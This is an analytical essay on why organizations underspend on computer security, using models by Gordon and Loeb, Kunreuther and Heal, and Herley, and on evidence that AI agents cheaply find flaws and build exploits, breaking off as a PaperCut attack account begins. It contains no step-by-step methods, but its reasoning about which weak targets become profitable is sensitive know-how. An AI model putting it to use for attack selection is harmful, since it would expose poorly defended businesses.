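# Will underinvestment in computer security persist once AI automates attack and defense?

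## Why do organizations spend too little on computer security?

Computer security is the work of keeping people from reading, altering or disabling computer systems without permission. It was a branch of engineering for most of its history, but around 2000 a few economists and engineers began to study it also as a problem of incentives, asking who pays for protection and who loses when it fails. Much of their work suggests that organizations tend to spend less on security than would be best for society, and that many spend less than would be best for themselves. Artificial intelligence now makes it cheaper both to attack systems and to find and repair their flaws. Whether that will narrow the gap in spending depends on why organizations underspend.

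A vulnerability is a defect in software or its configuration that an attacker could use to do something forbidden. An exploit is a method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the systems on which someone installs it. A breach occurs when an attacker gets in. Khalid's *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage* describes the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organizations' email. The attackers had exploits for four zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers can use before a patch exists. They read mailboxes, copied data and left hidden entrances for later use. By the time Microsoft released patches, they had breached thousands of servers, and the victims eventually included more than 30,000 organizations in the United States. Even with patches available,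 many organizations lacked the staff or skill to respond properly.

An organization underinvests in security when it spends less than the amount that minimizes total expected cost, which is security spending plus expected losses from the breaches that still happen. That amount depends on whose losses are counted. Underinvestment is private when the company would save itself money by spending more, and social when more spending would lower the total cost to everyone, including customers, suppliers and strangers.

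Private underinvestment is a kind of mistake. Khalid lists several causes from behavioral economics: executives assume that attackers will pick someone else, give this year's bill more weight than a later loss, and neglect rare events. Managers' interests can also differ from their employers'. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from famous suppliers because that choice is the least likely to get them fired. Better information or management could correct these problems. Social underinvestment is harder to correct because even a well-informed, well-run company would still spend too little from society's point of view.

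### Losses that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party making the decision. Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, took his main example from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The owners of those computers might gladly have paid $100 for antivirus software to protect themselves, but they would hardly have paid $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* describes work by Camp and Wolfram, who compared insecure computers to coal fires, whose owners do not pay for the smoke, and proposed tradable vulnerability credits modeled on carbon credits.

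In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, spread through an update to a popular accounting package. Within hours it reached multinational companies far from the conflict. The shipping company Maersk halted port operations around the world, and the drug maker Merck lost access to manufacturing systems. Khalid cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage, and argues that the accounting vendor had underinvested in security because it counted only its own costs and benefits. The estimate shows that harm to outsiders can far exceed anything a small vendor stands to lose, but establishing that this vendor underinvested would also require knowing how much it had spent and what adequate protection would have cost.

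### Security that depends on other people's security

Other firms' choices can also weaken a firm's reasons to protect itself. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) shows that when each firm's risk depends on what others do, identical firms may all invest in protection or all decline to, and either outcome is stable.

In their worked example, each of two firms faces a 20 percent chance of a loss of 1,000 that begins on its own premises. Protection costs 185 and removes that chance entirely. An unprotected neighbor adds a 10 percent chance of the same loss by contagion, which a firm's own protection cannot stop. If the neighbor has protection, the firm should buy it too, paying 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200. If the neighbor has none, buying protection leaves the firm with 185 in costs and 100 in expected losses from contagion, for a total of 285. Doing nothing costs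 an expected 280, which is the 200 from before plus 80 for contagion, since contagion matters only in the 80 percent of cases where the firm has not already suffered the loss. The firm therefore does nothing. If both firms reason this way, each expects to lose 280, when each could have had complete safety for 185.

A promise or an industry rule might be enough to move this pair to the better outcome, because neither firm would then want to back out. But at a price between 200 and 280, each firm would prefer to do nothing whatever its neighbor did, even though both would be better off if they were forced to buy.

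Computer networks make the disincentive worse, as Kunreuther and Heal point out, because a virus can spread to every machine, while a bomb in an airline's baggage explodes only once. In their network model, the most worth spending to protect one machine when all the others are unprotected is pL(1−q)^(n−1), where p is the chance of direct infection, L the loss, q the chance of contagion from each unprotected machine and n the number of machines. With the numbers above, that is 180 with one unprotected neighbor, about 77 with nine and about 1 with forty-nine. The effect is weaker in real networks, since a firm can often isolate some of its systems from the rest, but it is plausible that protection is worth less to a firm when others are unprotected.

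Free riding is a different problem, in which a firm spends little because it benefits from protection that others pay for. How much free riding to expect depends on how individual efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) distinguishes three cases, which *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) illustrates with the defense of a medieval city.

- Total effort: security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as in a war of attrition. Testing software for flaws is often like this.
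- Weakest link: security depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, as when each family guards one stretch of the city wall. A single careless programmer can introduce the vulnerability that undoes a whole program.
- Best effort (Varian's "best shot"): security depends on the highest effort anyone makes, as when two champions settle the matter in single combat.

In the total-effort case, let P(x) be the probability that the system holds when the efforts add up to x, and suppose that P rises with x but more and more slowly. A participant who gains B if the system holds, and who pays c for each unit of effort, stops where B·P′(x) = c. The best level of effort for society takes everyone's gains into account, so it is where the sum of all the Bs, times P′(x), equals the lowest cost per unit. This level is always higher. In Varian's voluntary outcome, the participant with the highest ratio of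 benefit to cost does all the work, even if another participant could do it at lower cost. For example, a hospital with a great deal to lose could end up doing expensive testing that its software supplier could have done cheaply. Adding more identical participants does not change the total voluntary effort, but it raises the amount that would be best for the group. The best-effort case has the same results.

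In the weakest-link case, no one can rely on a neighbor's stronger security, so this sort of free riding disappears. If the participants are identical, the best voluntary outcome is also the best for society, so mutual dependence alone does not prove underinvestment. Underinvestment comes from differences between participants. When they value security equally but face different costs, the one with the highest cost sets the level of security for all, whereas the social optimum depends on the average cost. The others might then gain by helping that participant pay.

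### Hidden quality and early release

An organization that wants to spend more on security has to find something worth buying. Anderson and Moore explain why this is difficult using the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Suppose a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might start by offering the average, $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain for sale, and the price drops toward $1,000.

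Software buyers cannot see how carefully a vendor has tested its code, and often the vendor does not know how secure the product is either. A vendor that spends more on security therefore cannot charge more for it, and will lose to a rival that spends the money on features.

Vendors' incentives can undermine independent testing of security products. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating these products, the vendor pays the laboratory. Anderson argued that this encourages vendors to seek out the most lenient laboratory. He contrasted it with the older Orange Book scheme, under which the US government carried out the evaluations and relied on the results itself. He drew on experience rather than statistics, reporting that the Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

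Vendors also have reasons to release software quickly. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, it costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, and customers find it expensive to switch once they have built their work around it. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, often an early one. Anderson thought it was perfectly rational in these markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

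A vendor building a platform, such as an operating system, must also attract outside developers to write programs for it, and strict security controls make those developers' work harder. Anderson explained the weak controls in Windows 95 and 98 this way. Anderson and Moore add that platform vendors often tighten security after they have captured the market, partly to lock customers in. These accounts fit the history of the personal computer well, though neither paper measures how much more secure the winning platforms would have been if the industry had moved more slowly.

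A vendor that releases software early saves money on testing, but its customers pay later for patching and breaches. A customer's apparent neglect may therefore begin with a flaw that the vendor could have avoided more cheaply.

### How much should a firm spend?

These arguments suggest which way spending errs, but not by how much. For that, economists often start from a model by Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let v be the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing more on security, and L the loss that a breach would cause. (Gordon and Loeb also allow for the chance that no one attacks; for simplicity, assume here that someone will.) The firm spends an amount z. In one of the simplest versions of the model, the probability of a breach then falls to

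v / (az + 1),

where a measures how productive the spending is. A firm that cares only about its average costs will want to minimize

z + vL / (az + 1).

The first term is the security budget and the second is the expected loss that remains. Another euro of spending is worthwhile as long as it saves more than one euro of expected loss. The saving from the last euro is avL/(az + 1)², and setting this equal to 1 gives az + 1 = √(vaL), or

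z = (√(vaL) − 1) / a.

Suppose a firm has a 20 percent chance of a breach that would cost it €5 million, and a is 0.00001 per euro. The first €100,000 of spending halves the risk to 10 percent, the second brings it to 6.7 percent and the third to 5 percent. Here vaL is 10, so the firm should spend about €216,000. That leaves a 6.3 percent chance of a breach, called the residual risk. Spending more would lower the risk further, but each extra euro would reduce the firm's expected losses by less than a euro.

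In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended the model to externalities by counting outsiders' losses along with the firm's own. If a breach would cost outsiders another €5 million, L becomes €10 million and the social optimum is about €347,000, with a residual risk of 4.5 percent. Moving from the private to the social optimum would cost the firm €131,000 and reduce its own expected losses by only €93,000. The firm would be about €38,000 worse off, so it has no reason to move. Outsiders' expected losses would also fall by €93,000, which would leave society as a whole about €54,000 better off.

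A small firm may have no financial reason to spend anything extra on security. The formula gives no positive amount when vaL is 1 or less. With the same v and a, this happens whenever the firm's own loss is €500,000 or less. If a business would lose €400,000 and its customers would lose another €400,000, the business rationally adds nothing to its security, although spending about €26,000 more would be best for everyone together.

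In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of breach function, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. The firm in the example has an expected loss of €1 million and spends about 22 percent of that; with its breach function, the share can never exceed 25 percent. If outsiders' losses are also counted, the 37 percent ceiling applies to the combined expected loss.

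Later work extended the ceiling to every breach function for which each additional euro cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the previous one. At the optimal level of spending, let S be the remaining risk and h the proportional rate at which the last euro cuts it. That euro reduces the expected loss by exactly one euro, so hSL = 1. Earlier euros cut the risk at least as fast, so S is at most v·e^(−hz). Together these imply that z/(vL) is at most hz·e^(−hz), which never exceeds 1/e.

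The 37 percent ceiling fails when money becomes more effective as the firm approaches complete safety. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) considers threats that a fixed sum can remove, and finds cases in which the best amount to spend approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. It can approach 100 percent if one technical condition is relaxed, on the smoothness of the function relating spending to risk. For example, if a firm expects to lose €1 million and can eliminate the threat in equal steps for €950,000, it should spend the full amount. Gordon and Loeb's later *Investing in Cybersecurity* accepts that the 37 percent rule does not always hold.

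Gordon and Loeb also assume that new spending brings no fixed costs, but in practice a large initial outlay can push the total past the ceiling. They leave out catastrophic losses, which a cautious firm would pay more to avoid than the average loss justifies. So 37 percent is a poor rule for a power grid, and for any organization it is a ceiling rather than a target. Even where the model fits, no one has a simple way to measure v, and a is at least as hard to measure.

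### When low spending is not underinvestment

A high number of breaches does not prove that organizations spend too little on security. Gordon and Loeb cite a survey in which 91 percent of respondents had detected a breach within the past year, and infer that many firms were not investing adequately, but their model does not support this inference. The firm in the example spends exactly what it should for its own purposes and still has about a one-in-sixteen chance of a breach. An obviously weak system does not prove neglect either. In the second of their two families of breach function, very vulnerable systems are so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing more on them. With one set of numbers, in which a breach costs $400,000, extra spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is between roughly 10 and 70 percent.

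A small budget is not good evidence of underinvestment either, because some security spending is wasted. When a customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, American banks had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain the burden of proof fell on the customer. Anderson and Moore report that British banks spent more on security than American banks, even though they could pass their losses on to customers, and still suffered more fraud. They attribute this to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, and say that British bank staff grew careless because they knew no one would take complaints seriously. The case supports the view that bad incentives cause insecurity, but it also means that a larger budget may do little good while the incentives stay the same.

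Other spending protects the buyer at someone else's expense. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may try the next one instead. A hidden device has the opposite effect. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a concealed system for tracking stolen cars. Because thieves cannot tell which cars have it, each owner who buys it makes car theft riskier in general and protects other owners too. Firms will tend to buy too little protection that also benefits others, and may buy too much of the kind that only moves the attacker to another target.

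In the base example, suppose that half of the breaches the firm prevents happen at similar companies instead. If we ignore losses to customers and other outsiders, each breach the firm prevents is then worth only half as much to society as to the firm. The socially optimal spending falls to about €124,000, so the firm's €216,000 is too much. If outsiders lose as much as the company that is breached, each breach does twice the harm that the company bears, but preventing two breaches at this firm reduces the total by only one. The two effects cancel exactly, and €216,000 is the right amount. Whether firms like this one underinvest therefore depends partly on how attackers choose their targets.

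## Why have weak defenses usually gone unpunished?

Around 2010, close to two billion people used the Internet, many without even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed in any year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains this in terms of the attacker's costs.

Most weak systems survive because no one makes a serious attempt on them. Security engineers had often assumed that a defender must block every possible attack, because an attacker will keep trying until one works. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, pointed out that attackers cannot do this to everyone. Even if there were two million attackers, Internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

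### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money will go after a target when the expected gain exceeds the cost, or pG > C, where p is the chance of success, G is the amount taken if the attack succeeds, and C is the cost of an attempt. The expected gain, pG, is an average over all attempts, including failures. Herley's C includes the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money.

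Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking $20,000 from a company. An attempt then brings in $1,000 on average. If it requires $5,000 of skilled labor, the attacker loses $4,000 on average and will leave the company alone. If it costs $50, the attacker makes $950 on average.

The same condition determines how good the company's defenses have to be. If an attempt costs $5,000, it is profitable only if the chance of success is above 25 percent. If it costs $50, the company has to keep that chance below 0.25 percent to make the attack unprofitable. A company that attackers could breach 5 percent of the time therefore goes from safe to badly exposed when the cost of an attempt falls from $5,000 to $50, even though its own systems haven't changed.

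A company should also spend less on security when attackers have little interest in it. In the example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm with €5 million at stake should spend about €216,000 if someone is certain to attack. If the chance of an attack is t, the expected loss shrinks in proportion, and vaL falls from 10 to 10t. If that chance is below 10 percent, the firm does best to spend nothing extra. If a breach would cost outsiders another €5 million, extra spending becomes worthwhile for society once the chance of attack passes 5 percent. Low spending can therefore be a sound business decision if the firm has judged attackers' interest correctly.

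### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Herley calls an attack scalable if its total cost rises much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Phishing, in which attackers send fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, is usually scalable. According to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on one of his talks, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million. An attack is non-scalable, or targeted, if each victim requires separate work, such as researching an employee or keeping up a long correspondence.

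Targeted attackers reach so few people that they need to earn far more from each. Herley cites a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. At the US minimum wage, that sum would cover 386 hours of work, so an attacker who spent one hour on each person could target only 386 people. To match the spammer's revenue, this attacker would have to earn about 900,000 times as much per person.

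Attackers therefore have reason to target only people or organizations that are visibly much more valuable than average. Where a few targets hold most of the value, this rules out nearly everyone. Herley notes that fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth.

Mass attackers care about the average result. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, give the example of bank customers who use their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name might open an occasional account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts would yield. They conclude that the defense against a mass attacker depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as in Varian's total-effort case. This makes free riding possible. If enough people choose good passwords, guessing stops being profitable, and attackers may give up before they reach those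 who chose bad ones.

Obscure software has had similar protection because its small number of users limits what an attacker can earn. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and building an exploit. A program with 10,000 users may be easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. If each victim yields $1, an exploit for the popular program is profitable if it costs less than $10 million, whereas one for the obscure program has to cost less than $10,000. Attackers could use one attack on many people or tailor attacks to a few targets, but they could almost never tailor attacks to many. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could remove this restriction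 by doing the work that each target requires.

Even when profitable victims exist, attackers have to find them. Let d be the share of potential targets that would yield a profit, and T the share of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to break even. Herley shows that when d is small, the attacker needs a visible sign that is at least T/d times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. If one organization in 10,000 is profitable and one attempt in 20 must succeed, the sign must be at least 500 times as common among profitable targets. For comparison, a mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely to flag a woman who has breast cancer as one who does not.

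An attacker with a weaker sign of which targets are profitable can still make money by attacking only the most obvious ones, but will miss most of the profitable targets. In one of Herley's illustrations, the attacker goes after less than 1 percent of them. When attempts cost less, a less reliable sign is enough. If a success brings in $20,000 and an attempt costs $5,000, one attempt in four has to succeed for the attacker to break even. If one target in 10,000 is profitable, the sign must then be 2,500 times as common among profitable targets as among all targets. At $50 an attempt, one success in 400 is enough, and the required ratio falls to 25.

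### The work that follows a break-in

Getting into a system does not by itself earn the attacker anything. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover fraud, so thieves have relied on "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a way that no one can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley concluded that thieves were limited by how many mules they could recruit rather than how many passwords they could steal. Hijacked computers in developed countries also earned little, selling for about $100 to $180 per thousand.

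These figures describe crime against consumers around 2010. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment to unlock them, has made it easier to profit from organizations. Carlini and colleagues note that it works on almost any system that holds data and that criminals can get the tools ready-made. But someone may still have to negotiate with the victim and launder the payment.

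Suppose this work costs $8,000 for each successful attack. Since the attacker pays only after a success, it adds an average of $400 to the cost of an attempt that succeeds 5 percent of the time. If an attempt costs $50, attacking a victim who would pay $20,000 still yields an average profit of $550. The smallest payment that makes an attack worthwhile is $8,000 + C/p, which is $108,000 when an attempt costs $5,000 and $9,000 when it costs $50. Automating the break-in would therefore expose many smaller companies, but a company that would pay less than $8,000 would be unprofitable to attack even if break-ins were free.

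Human work also limits how many victims a gang can handle. If its negotiators can deal with 100 victims a year, breaking into 1,000 companies mostly lets it choose the 100 richest, though it may be able to sell access to the others. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and managing customers as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses.

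### Waiting to see what attackers do

Even a company that expects attacks may not know which of its weaknesses attackers will use. Böhme and Moore (2010) model this problem as an "iterated weakest link." In their numerical example, a defender owns an asset worth $1 million that faces 25 possible threats, each with its own defense. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000 and so on. A successful attack causes a loss of $25,000. In each round, the defender decides which defenses to buy. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable.

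A defender whose estimates are exact buys 11 defenses at the start. These block every attack that costs $25,000 or less, and no one attacks. The table shows what happens as the estimates become less reliable, where σ measures how far the true costs tend to be from the estimates.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Defenses bought, if the defender can buy only once | Rounds with an attack | Defenses bought at the start, if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
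|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At σ = 1, a defender that can add defenses later buys fewer at the start and suffers more attacks. But it earns a 52.8 percent return on its security spending, compared with 31.2 percent for a defender that must buy everything at once, because it spends less on defenses against attacks that never come. At σ = 4, a defender that must buy everything at once buys no defenses, because it cannot tell which ones will matter.

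Böhme and Moore use payment cards as a real-world example. When British banks began to require PINs in shops, fraud in shops fell, as the banks expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the physical card more quickly than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began to issue devices that check PINs for online transactions.

Böhme and Moore call the defender's initial restraint underinvestment, but it is not private underinvestment in the usual sense if waiting minimizes the defender's own total costs. It may still be underinvestment from society's point of view because, as they acknowledge, the model leaves out harm to other people. The case for waiting depends on the defender surviving the first attack. In their example, an attack costs the defender only 2.5 percent of the asset's value, and the defender can fix the weakness before the next round.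 Waiting would look much worse if one attack could ruin the defender, or if attackers could exploit several weaknesses before the defender had fixed the first.

### Organizations that attackers have had no time for

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that what they call trailing-edge organizations have relied on "security by obscurity", meaning that attackers had too little reason to bother with them. These organizations have old software, few security staff and slow patching. Before AI, people had to choose targets, find their way through unfamiliar networks and make decisions during an attack. Few people had the training to do this, and many of those who did could earn a comfortable living in the software industry. There were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers.

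As evidence of weak defenses, they cite a UK government survey in which 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19 percent had trained staff in security during the past year. In the latest edition, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, these figures are 34, 47 and 19 percent, based on 2,112 businesses surveyed between August and December 2025. Only the increase in two-factor authentication is clearly more than sampling error, and it came largely from businesses with fewer than ten employees.

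The averages mostly reflect these very small businesses because they are by far the most common kind. Only 14 percent of them had trained staff, compared with 84 percent of businesses with 250 or more employees. The policy figures may also overstate neglect, because almost half of all businesses pay an outside security provider, which might install updates promptly even if the business has no written policy.

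The survey also suggests that weak defenses rarely lead to serious losses. About 43 percent of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, mostly phishing. Only 1 percent reported ransomware, down from 3 percent a year earlier. Among businesses that had noticed a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive incident was £0, and 5 percent, or roughly 2 percent of all businesses, put it at £4,000 or more. This fits Herley's account, in which almost everyone faces cheap mass attacks but few face costly targeted ones.

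Large businesses reported breaches or attacks more often than the smallest ones (69 percent against 42 percent), despite having much stronger defenses, as one would expect if attackers choose targets more for their value than for their weakness. But large businesses also have more employees to receive phishing emails and more security staff to notice them. The cost figures are businesses' own estimates, which miss attacks that no one noticed and, as DSIT warns, do not fully reflect rare, extreme losses. Those losses could account for much of the expected cost, so a median cost of £0 does not show that spending little on security is wise.

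Murphy and Stone report that trailing-edge organizations tend to increase their spending sharply after a successful attack, much like the defender in Böhme and Moore's model. Waiting can be expensive. An audit of the credit bureau Equifax found eight deficiencies in how it managed patches, but the company did not follow the recommendations. Years later, in 2017, attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax paid at least $380 million in compensation and rebuilt its security division. Murphy and Stone also cite research on healthcare organizations in which voluntary spending before an attack was the strongest indicator of good security. This is evidence against waiting, although organizations that spend early may also be better managed in other ways.

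The evidence that attackers' labor was the main limit on attacks is mostly indirect. Murphy and Stone cite the many poorly defended companies that no one has seriously attacked, and the Conti ransomware gang's unfilled jobs for skilled staff. The unfilled jobs support their view, but the unattacked companies are harder to interpret because anything else that holds attackers back would have the same effect.

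### Fear, detection and a shortage of easy victims

The risk of arrest is one such constraint, and Murphy and Stone include it in their account. Investigators have identified many attackers from reused code, working hours and other human habits, and US prosecutors have pursued suspects abroad. This risk adds to the attacker's costs in the break-even condition. If each attempt carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of arrest, and the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid prison, the risk adds $100 per attempt. That is a small addition to the cost of a $5,000 attempt, but it triples the cost of a $50 one. An attacker who automated a thousand attempts would face a nearly 10 percent chance of arrest.

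Fear of arrest could become a more important limit as AI makes the technical work easier, unless AI also makes attackers harder to identify. Murphy and Stone expect that it will, at least for a while, because an AI system can write new exploits, work at any hour and leave fewer clues about its operator.

Some criminals also avoid targets that might provoke a government. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, which draws on a panel of practitioners, mentions a ransomware gang that apologized after one of its affiliates attacked a children's hospital. Murphy and Stone doubt that such restraint explains why attacks have been so limited, or that it will last. They argue that collective restraint will become harder as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers cannot always predict the damage they will cause. The alleged attackers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel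 pipeline, said after the 2021 attack that they had not meant to cause widespread shortages. These examples suggest that criminals do worry about how governments will react. But that worry better explains why they would spare hospitals and pipelines than why they would spare an obscure furniture maker, since attacking a furniture maker is unlikely to provoke any government.

Governments' own hackers may not need to make a profit, so the break-even condition does little to predict when they will attack. In 2017 a program called WannaCry, which investigators attributed to North Korea, encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers. Murphy and Stone put the losses at more than $4 billion, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. One member of Golden Gate Institute's panel argued that lack of intelligence about targets, rather than lack of technical skill, generally limits state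 attackers. Another argued that states hold back because they are vulnerable themselves.

Detection also limits attacks, because each attempt gives defenders a chance to notice the method and block it. A zero-day loses much of its value once the vendor has released a patch, and sending more phishing emails to the same company makes it more likely that an employee will report one. An attacker with cheap labor may therefore do better to target more companies than to keep trying the same one, especially if those companies do not share information about attacks. The risk of detection does little to protect organizations that attackers have not yet targeted.

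Attackers may also run out of easy victims. One of Golden Gate Institute's panelists said that when a cheap exploit appears, ransomware groups scan the Internet, attack the vulnerable organizations they find and, within a couple of weeks, have "used up" the victims. A lull follows until the next exploit. If this is typical, attackers already have enough labor for the simplest attacks but lack new exploits. This is compatible with Murphy and Stone's broader claim, because the organizations exposed to one exploit are only a small part of those that a patient human could break into. But the panelist's account suggests that AI could increase attacks on weak organizations by producing exploits more often, even if it saved little labor in using them.

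Herley argued in a 2013 talk that independent attackers also reduce one another's returns by competing for the same victims. Hughes and colleagues found signs that crowded markets are limiting new kinds of AI-assisted crime. They searched for evidence in a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years, and found little to suggest that AI had lowered the skill needed to enter cybercrime or disrupted established criminal businesses. Beginners got less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts that were already circulating. AI had made the most difference in businesses that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

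Their study covers the ordinary criminal underground, not states or serious organized crime, and only the early adoption of AI, up to the beginning of 2026. But it suggests that technical skill was not the main thing limiting many low-level criminals, because they could already buy or copy what they needed. If the bottlenecks are administration and cashing out, cheaper break-ins will produce fewer additional victims than Murphy and Stone expect, at least until attackers automate that work too.

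## How much cheaper has AI made attacks?

An attacker who wants money has to pick targets, find a way in, spread from the first machine to the rest of the network, and turn that control into cash. Some of this was cheap long before AI, since software could scan the Internet for machines running a particular program and phishing emails cost almost nothing to send. AI has mainly reduced the cost of the skilled technical work between picking targets and cashing out, such as finding flaws, building exploits and moving through an unfamiliar network.

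How much this lowers the total cost of an attack depends on how much of that cost was for technical work. Suppose that in the earlier example of a $5,000 attempt, $4,000 pays for technical work and $1,000 for everything else. If AI does the technical work for $10, that part becomes 400 times cheaper, but the whole attempt costs $1,010, which is only about five times cheaper.

### The $50 comparison

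Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, reported that AI agents had completed security tasks for under $50 that would typically cost close to $100,000 if human researchers did them. (An agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions by itself.) Frost, an executive at a security company, retold the comparison but described the larger figure as the cost of "a human team".

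The comparison comes from a study by the cloud security company Wiz and the AI security lab Irregular, which Irregular describes in *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*. The researchers built ten websites, each with a flaw modeled on a real break-in at a company such as an airline or a bank. An agent had to find the flaw and use it to retrieve a hidden code. Three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each solved the same nine tasks. Counting failed runs, the average cost of a success was under $1 for six of the tasks and between $1 and $10 for the other three. At those averages, one success on each of the nine would cost less than $36 in total.

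The $100,000 figure is harder to justify. Irregular lists bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, for eight of the ten tasks. They total $92,300, which is probably where the figure came from, but $12,000 of that is for the one task the models failed.

A bounty can far exceed the cost of the labor needed to find a flaw, because companies often set it according to how much harm the flaw could do. A skilled person might need only an afternoon to find a flaw that earns $20,000. An experienced tester solved all ten tasks beforehand to check that they were fair. If that had taken 40 hours at $100 an hour, the human cost would have been $4,000, and AI would have been about 80 times cheaper rather than 2,000 times. But bounty hunters earn nothing for searches that fail, so their bounties have to cover that time as well. The models avoided most of this searching because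 the researchers pointed them at websites they knew were vulnerable.

When the researchers gave the agents a whole domain to explore instead of a single website, the agents solved fewer tasks and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Successes were still very cheap, at $1 to $10 each. The agents did worse on a real incident. One spent about an hour and 500 actions looking for how an intruder had got into a customer's system, and found nothing. A human investigator then searched more widely and found it in about five minutes.

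In three of the nine solved tasks, a single run succeeded only 30 to 60 percent of the time, which is a small obstacle for an attacker who can try again. If each run costs about $2 and succeeds 30 percent of the time, five runs cost about $10 and have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. These figures include only the fees for running the models. Irregular points out that they exclude the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying the person who supervises it.

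### Newer models and live networks

Models have improved since those tests. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) revisits tasks that the research organization RAND had earlier given to people. RAND's participants had eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost no one solved the harder tasks, even among people with some background in security.

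The researchers then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available to the public in April 2026. It solved every task in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process hung.

Between these studies, the models improved, and an agent that could run commands itself replaced a chatbot whose advice a person had to carry out. The results cannot show how much each change contributed, though an attacker benefits from both. A more serious limitation is that no one was defending the target systems. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include defenders who can notice an attack and respond.

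A Stanford University experiment, reported by Euronews (2025), came closer to real conditions by letting human testers and AI agents search the university's own network of about 8,000 devices. Stanford's agent, ARTEMIS, found nine vulnerabilities, and 82 percent of its reports were valid. It came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten human testers. However, the humans and agents all had permission to be on the network, so the result is weak evidence of how well ARTEMIS would have avoided detection.

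AI also speeds up turning a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit. Digital Today reports that Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows. For one of the Windows flaws, the model produced its first demonstration exploit in 31 minutes. The researchers found that the model could do in hours what had previously taken weeks. A demonstration may need more work before it runs reliably on other people's machines.

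Criminals have had some success with this kind of work too. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

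### The PaperCut campaign

A few months later, an attacker used AI for most stages of a large campaign against PaperCut, a program that organizations use to manage printing. The security firm GreyNoise, which runs a network of sensors to study attackers, had been tracking one of the machines involved and reconstructed the operation almost minute by minute.

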